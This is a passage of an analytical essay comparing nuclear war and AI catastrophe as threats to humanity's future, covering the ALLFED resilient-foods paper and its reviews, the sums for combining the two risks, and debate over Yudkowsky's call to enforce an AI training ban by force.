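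To test the result, the researchers moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until the next dollar did more good in AI safety. The survey version needed three such changes: a war probability of 0.0048% a year, a loss of 0.005% from a 10% food shortfall, and preparations that prevent 3% of the damage from nuclear war. Sandberg's version needed five. No single input therefore decides the result if the ranges are right, but the test does not show that they are. The researchers did not test the AI half of the model in this way, and neither combination of changes lowered the loss share of nuclear war.

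Denkenberger, Sandberg and the same co-authors had already tried this approach on the loss of electricity in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021). The causes they consider include solar storms, cyber attacks, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that disable power grids. The draft puts the loss share of a worldwide loss of industry at 16%, the average answer in a poll of a conference audience, or 7% on Sandberg's inputs. The confidence that the last dollar spent on preparation does more good than spending on AI safety was 88% with the poll and 50% with Sandberg's inputs.

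The 16% estimate for losing industry everywhere is a useful check on the 42% estimate for nuclear war. The resilient foods paper assumes that the war leaves most of the world's industry running, so it seems odd that the war would destroy more than twice as much value. The war might do more political damage, but it is also likely that different groups of people gave different guesses.

### The reviews and the reply

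The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, which rated it 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 overall. Anca Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, gave the 80 and praised the presentation, but asked whether the two halves of the model could be independent. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and friend of Sandberg's, gave the 65, though he did not feel qualified to judge the modelling. He thought policymakers might mistake "84% confidence" for the result of an experiment.

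The lowest rating came from Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. Alex Bates, who had worked on cost-effectiveness for ten years, objected to comparing resilient foods with AI safety instead of with doing nothing. A mediocre project can look excellent beside a very poor one, even if neither is worth funding. He also described Sandberg's version as a survey of one person, who was an author of the paper. He thought it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, partly because the model seemed to assume that supply chains would survive and that the new foods could quickly replace the old. He also faulted the paper for not trying different discount rates, which he thought might reverse the conclusion. He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI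 safety to resilient foods on the strength of this paper.

In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) said that Sandberg had not seen the survey's inputs before choosing his own. They agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and that discount rates deserved further work. They had chosen AI safety for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

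They also answered Bates's point about absolute value. Their median result was that each dollar spent on resilient foods preserves 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future. They converted this to 5% of the future per billion dollars, which is 10,000 times their figure of 0.0005% for the least productive spending by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The conversion seems wrong, because 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ multiplied by a billion is 20%, not 5%. With either figure, an advantage of at least 10,000 times over spending that a large grantmaker already funded is a reason to suspect the inputs. The cost and the share of harm prevented are the most likely to be wrong, as Bates said, and the 42% loss share would also inflate the result.

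His criticisms of the survey apply directly to the century comparison because they concern the input that determines its result. The criticisms about cost and supply chains affect only how cheaply the loss could be prevented, so they don't apply directly to the comparison.

### Inputs that are out of date

The journal article appeared on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Relations between Russia and the United States have since become much worse, but the paper's method would now give a slightly lower chance of nuclear war, because four more years without one raise b from 77.19 to 81.19 and reduce the average from 0.78% to 0.75% a year. The method counts only wars and ignores how close any crisis came to causing one, so someone who thinks the invasion made war more likely has to raise the figure by judgement.

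The AI inputs are more out of date. The paper cites GPT-3 as a recent advance in AI and puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. More people probably work on AI safety now than the 500 it projected by the time dangerous systems arrived, and total spending is likely to go well beyond $3 billion. If it reached $30 billion, the next dollar would be a tenth as valuable under the model's assumption about returns, which would strengthen the case for resilient foods.

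Faster progress in AI has the opposite effect. Denkenberger and colleagues expected general AI either to destroy humanity or to provide much better ways of surviving a food crisis, so preparations made now would matter only until it arrived. If it arrives in ten years, the preparations Sandberg assessed would be useful for ten years instead of 75, and his estimate of their value would fall by about seven-eighths.

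By the same reasoning, the century comparison changes if advanced AI arrives in 20 years and nuclear war no longer threatens the long-run future after that. At 0.6% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in those 20 years is about 11%. With a loss share of 42%, the expected loss is 4.8%, slightly below the 5.4% from AI. With Sandberg's inputs, the expected loss from nuclear war is about 0.7%.

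## Adding the benefits of an action that affects both risks

Some actions would lower the chance of nuclear war and of AI catastrophe together. Suppose two rival powers set up a diplomatic channel through which officials can explain a missile test, or warn each other that an AI system has escaped control. In this invented case, the channel lowers the chance of a large nuclear war by 0.2 pp and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.05 pp. Its benefit in future value is the sum of the two gains:

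benefit = (fall in nuclear probability × L_n) + (fall in AI probability × L_a)

Replacing the loss shares with death tolls gives the benefit in lives saved. If the war would kill 5 billion people and the AI catastrophe 8 billion, the channel saves an expected 10 million lives from war and 4 million from AI, so preventing war deaths makes up 71% of the total.

Measured in future value, the result depends heavily on L_n. The table uses three values for L_n. The lowest, 0.1%, includes only the chance of extinction in the earlier worked example. The middle value, 7%, is Sandberg's figure, and the highest, 42%, is the average answer to ALLFED's survey. Benefits are given as percentages of future value.

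| L_n | Nuclear part | Total if L_a is 100% | Nuclear share | Total if L_a is 50% | Nuclear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.0502% | 0.4% | 0.0252% | 0.8% |
| 7% | 0.014% | 0.064% | 22% | 0.039% | 36% |
| 42% | 0.084% | 0.134% | 63% | 0.109% | 77% |

The channel cuts the chance of war by four times as much as it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the nuclear part of the benefit is larger than the AI part whenever L_n is more than a quarter of L_a. Between the top and bottom rows, the nuclear part grows 420-fold, but the total with L_a at 100% grows only 2.7-fold. A government therefore has less need to settle the dispute over L_n when deciding whether to fund the channel than when deciding whether to fund a purely nuclear measure.

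The rule is accurate only for small changes, because the same future cannot be lost twice. That is why Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10%, 3% and 5% into 17%, not 18%. Similarly, if the AI risk is 10% and L_a is 100%, a tenth of the value that the channel would save from war is lost to AI anyway, so with L_n at 7% the nuclear part is 0.0126% instead of 0.014%. The difference hardly matters here, but it would for a programme that removed a 50% chance of a war with an L_n of 42% and a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys everything. Adding the two benefits gives 71% of future value, but the programme would raise the expected value of the future from 39.5% of its full amount to 100%, a gain of 60.5 percentage points.

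Nobody could measure a fall of 0.2 pp, and for some policies experts do not even know whether the nuclear term is positive or negative. For example, Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, notes that scholars disagree about whether a state should promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

### Three errors in the sum

The simplest error is to add the reductions in probability without weighting each by the value that catastrophe would destroy. Counted this way, the channel reduces risk by 0.25 pp in total and looks slightly better than a research project that cuts the AI risk by 0.2 pp. But if L_a is 100% and L_n is 7%, the research preserves 0.2% of the future's value, three times as much as the channel.

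The same error can occur within the nuclear term. Shulman and Thornley support Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war partly with an 11% forecast from Metaculus for thermonuclear war before 2070. Metaculus would count a war in which two countries each set off 50 devices of at least 10 kilotons outside their own territory, which might kill far fewer than 5 billion people. Ruhl cites Rodriguez's averages of other forecasts, which give a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. If the channel reduced the risk of every kind of nuclear war by the same proportion, only about 0.07 pp of its 0.2 pp reduction would come from wars between those two countries. That part would save 3.5 million expected lives instead of 10 million, and the remaining wars would need a smaller death toll and loss share. Ruhl argues that larger wars are disproportionately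 worse, both for people alive now and for the long run, so a single average can be badly misleading when an action mostly prevents small wars.

Another error is to count a war's effect on AI twice, once in L_n and once in the fall in AI probability. Suppose a large war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 pp, and that this accounts for 5 of the 7 points in L_n. Preventing 0.2 pp of war then prevents 0.01 pp of AI catastrophe. If the channel's 0.05 pp already includes this 0.01, there are two correct ways to do the sum:

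- Keep L_n at 7% and take the 0.01 out of the AI term: 0.014% + 0.04% = 0.054%.
- Keep the AI term whole and cut L_n to 2%: 0.004% + 0.05% = 0.054%.

Using 7% and 0.05 pp together gives 0.064%, nearly a fifth too much.

The influence can also run the other way. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid AI progress would raise the risk of nuclear war, for example if new weapons left a country unable to strike back after an attack, or if one power was about to outmatch everyone else. An agreement to slow AI might therefore prevent some nuclear wars. Those wars belong in the nuclear term, so an analyst has to leave them out of L_a to avoid counting them twice.

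The third error is to add deaths to a figure for future value that already includes them. Suppose the future is worth 16 billion lives, including the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction destroys 16 billion, and adding 8 billion deaths brings the total to 24 billion, which overstates the loss by half. With trillions of future lives, the error would be too small to notice. For a war that humanity survives, the easier mistake is to omit the deaths. L_n leaves out the people the war kills, so their deaths have to be added.

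### Putting deaths and future value in one sum

Calculating a single total requires converting between the two units. Let F be the value of everyone not yet born, measured in present lives. The loss from a war that kills 5 billion people is 5 billion + L_n × F, and the loss from extinction is 8 billion + F. F excludes people now alive, so no death is counted twice. The table sets L_n at 9.8%, the result of the earlier worked example, and shows the channel's value in present lives.

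| F | Loss from the war | Loss from extinction | War ÷ extinction | Channel: nuclear part | Channel: AI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 billion | 8 billion | 0.62 | 10 million | 4 million |
| 8 billion | 5.8 billion | 16 billion | 0.36 | 11.6 million | 8 million |
| 1,000 billion | 103 billion | 1,008 billion | 0.10 | 206 million | 504 million |

The nuclear part of the channel's benefit is the larger one if F is below about 20 billion.

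F is zero for someone with a strict person-affecting view and for a government that uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley expect such a government to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave later generations enormous weight. Even if they are right about the total, the government with F at zero would put a larger share of its spending into preventing nuclear war.

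If F is 8 billion, everyone would pay as much to remove a risk that no later generations will exist as to remove an equal risk of their own death. If a life is worth $10 million, each person would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity has no descendants. If each would pay only $100, F is 800 million. Shulman and Thornley think most people care about future generations to a limited extent, so F may well be this low for a democracy. F could rise, though, since they also suggest that longtermists try to persuade people to care more.

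Someone who counts every future life equally would choose a much higher F. If existential risk stays at 20% a century, as in Thorstad's pessimistic case, humanity can expect about four more centuries like this one. With about 10 billion births in each, F is about 40 billion and the ratio of war to extinction is 0.19. People who expect the danger to pass would put F in the trillions. The exact figure matters little, because the ratio is already close to its limit of 0.098 when F is above 1 trillion.

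These sums assume that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. The loss from a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would be L_a × F, plus the harm to people living under it.

When the choice of F would change a decision, it is better to report lives saved now and later value saved as separate totals. With L_n at 9.8%, the channel saves 14 million expected lives now and about 0.07% of the value of later generations. Suppose an arms-control programme would cut the chance of war by 0.3 pp without affecting AI risk. It would save 15 million expected lives and 0.03% of later value. The channel is better if F is above 2.5 billion. A minister who sees both totals for each option can compare them using their own F, whereas a single total already has one built in. If the arms-control programme saved only 12 million lives, the channel would be better at every F. A single total is most useful to a donor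 who has already chosen an F and has many projects to rank.

### When one risk falls and the other rises

Some actions would make an AI catastrophe less likely and a nuclear war more likely. A government might sabotage a rival's AI project, for example, and the rival might retaliate. The action is worthwhile if the fall in AI probability × L_a is greater than the rise in nuclear probability × L_n. So for each point of AI risk removed, the most nuclear risk worth accepting is

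L_a ÷ L_n

Measured in deaths, this is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6 points. Measured in future value, with L_a at 100%, it is 2.4 points if L_n is 42%, 14 if L_n is 7%, and 1,000 if L_n is 0.1%. If L_a is 50%, the three future-value figures halve.

Suppose a cyberattack on the rival's data centres would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 pp and raise the chance of a large nuclear war by 2 pp. In expectation, the attack would prevent 40 million deaths and cause 100 million. With L_n at 42%, it would preserve 0.5% of the future's value and lose 0.84%. With L_n at 7%, it would preserve 0.5% and lose 0.14%. Two governments could agree on every probability and still disagree about the attack if only one of them thinks survivors would rebuild a good world.

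Governments would not use an impartial scale. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, examines the premises behind the idea that states might deter each other from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. One premise is that China expects to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States builds ASI alone, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. China's leaders might sabotage the American project to prevent that, even at a large risk of nuclear war, and even if the American system would have done what its makers wanted and most of humanity's future was safe. In that case the sabotage would do little or nothing to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, so on an impartial scale almost any added nuclear risk would be too much.

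Enforcing a ban on advanced AI has a further downside if it requires a powerful global authority. If that authority did as much lasting harm as the strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the ban would have to prevent at least 5 percentage points of total loss before it was worth accepting any added nuclear risk.

### Yudkowsky's ranking

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a ranking of this kind to policy in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article in TIME. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little, because he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as methods improved. Governments would track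 every specialised chip and be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They would tell each other openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk" of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they refused to stop developing advanced AI. His own article called for conventional strikes, even on a country that might respond with nuclear weapons, but not for nuclear threats.

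Extinction is worse than a survivable nuclear war in deaths, and in future value for nearly anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth having. Whether a strike to enforce the ban is justified also depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the strike would change those probabilities. The table assumes that enforcing the ban halves the risk of extinction from AI, and shows roughly how much added risk of a war that kills 5 billion people would be worth accepting in return.

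| AI risk without the ban | Counting deaths | L_n = 42% | L_n = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79 pp | any | any |
| 20% | 16 pp | 24 pp | any |
| 5% | 4 pp | 6 pp | 36 pp |
| 1% | 0.8 pp | 1.2 pp | 7 pp |

Readers of the article argued about these rows. One, who put the chance of doom below 20%, thought the plan was "absolutely insane" for anyone with an estimate that low, but made sense for someone who put it above 99%, as he believed Yudkowsky did. In another discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter said that nearly everyone would reject the proposal if the risk were 1%. Someone replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million. A 1.6% chance of a war that kills 5 billion has the same expected toll, so even a small AI risk would justify some nuclear risk if the threat reliably removed the AI risk.

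The stronger objection is that the plan might not remove the AI risk. The reader who called the plan insane was thinking of an attack on Chinese data centres, and believed China would never give up a central national goal because of a danger most people cannot see. A nuclear power given such an ultimatum might refuse, hide its data centres and work faster. The nuclear risk would then have risen while the AI risk stayed the same or grew, and no loss share could make that worthwhile. Another reader answered that Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. But someone pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons.

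Readers also disagreed about whether a treaty could authorise such strikes. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that no treaty permits force against a country that has not signed it unless that country attacks first, and that governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons without such a treaty. The commenter thought the precedent would be very dangerous. Others said states might well have used force against a country that openly flouted the ban on biological weapons.

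Two readers raised objections that apply to every calculation in this section. One thought that a quick expected-value calculation should not persuade anyone to call for strikes on nuclear powers. The other said that people should hesitate to take extreme action on an estimate they know is far from most experts', though he was much less worried about advising governments, which also hear from other experts. This is good advice for choosing a row of the table. A government that used the median AI researcher's 5% would accept at most about 4 percentage points of added nuclear risk, measured by deaths, and only if it believed that enforcement would halve the AI risk.

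Yudkowsky has kept to his position. He and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, says that saving humanity would justify limited military action, "or even war" if the country that broke the ban chose to escalate. They expect force would rarely be necessary, because leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would have no reason to build it. That argument works only if the leaders share their near-certainty that it would. The page concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The median AI researcher in Grace's survey gave a 5% chance.

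In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals, partly because it would not work. He argues that if someone stopped one company, others would buy its chips and humanity would die slightly later. By the same reasoning, a state that sabotaged a single rival while other projects continued might barely reduce the probability of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky defends force only to enforce a ban that covers everyone. His example is North Korea, which is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret data centre, he would have the great powers demand that it shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

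This case is much easier to defend than a strike on Russia or China, because the war would probably be smaller. Counting deaths alone, removing 0.1 pp of AI extinction risk would justify a 40 pp risk of a war in which North Korean retaliation killed 20 million people, but only a 0.16 pp risk of a war that killed 5 billion. But a 1% chance that the smaller war drew in the larger nuclear powers and killed 5 billion people would add 50 million expected deaths, more than the 20 million from North Korea's own weapons.
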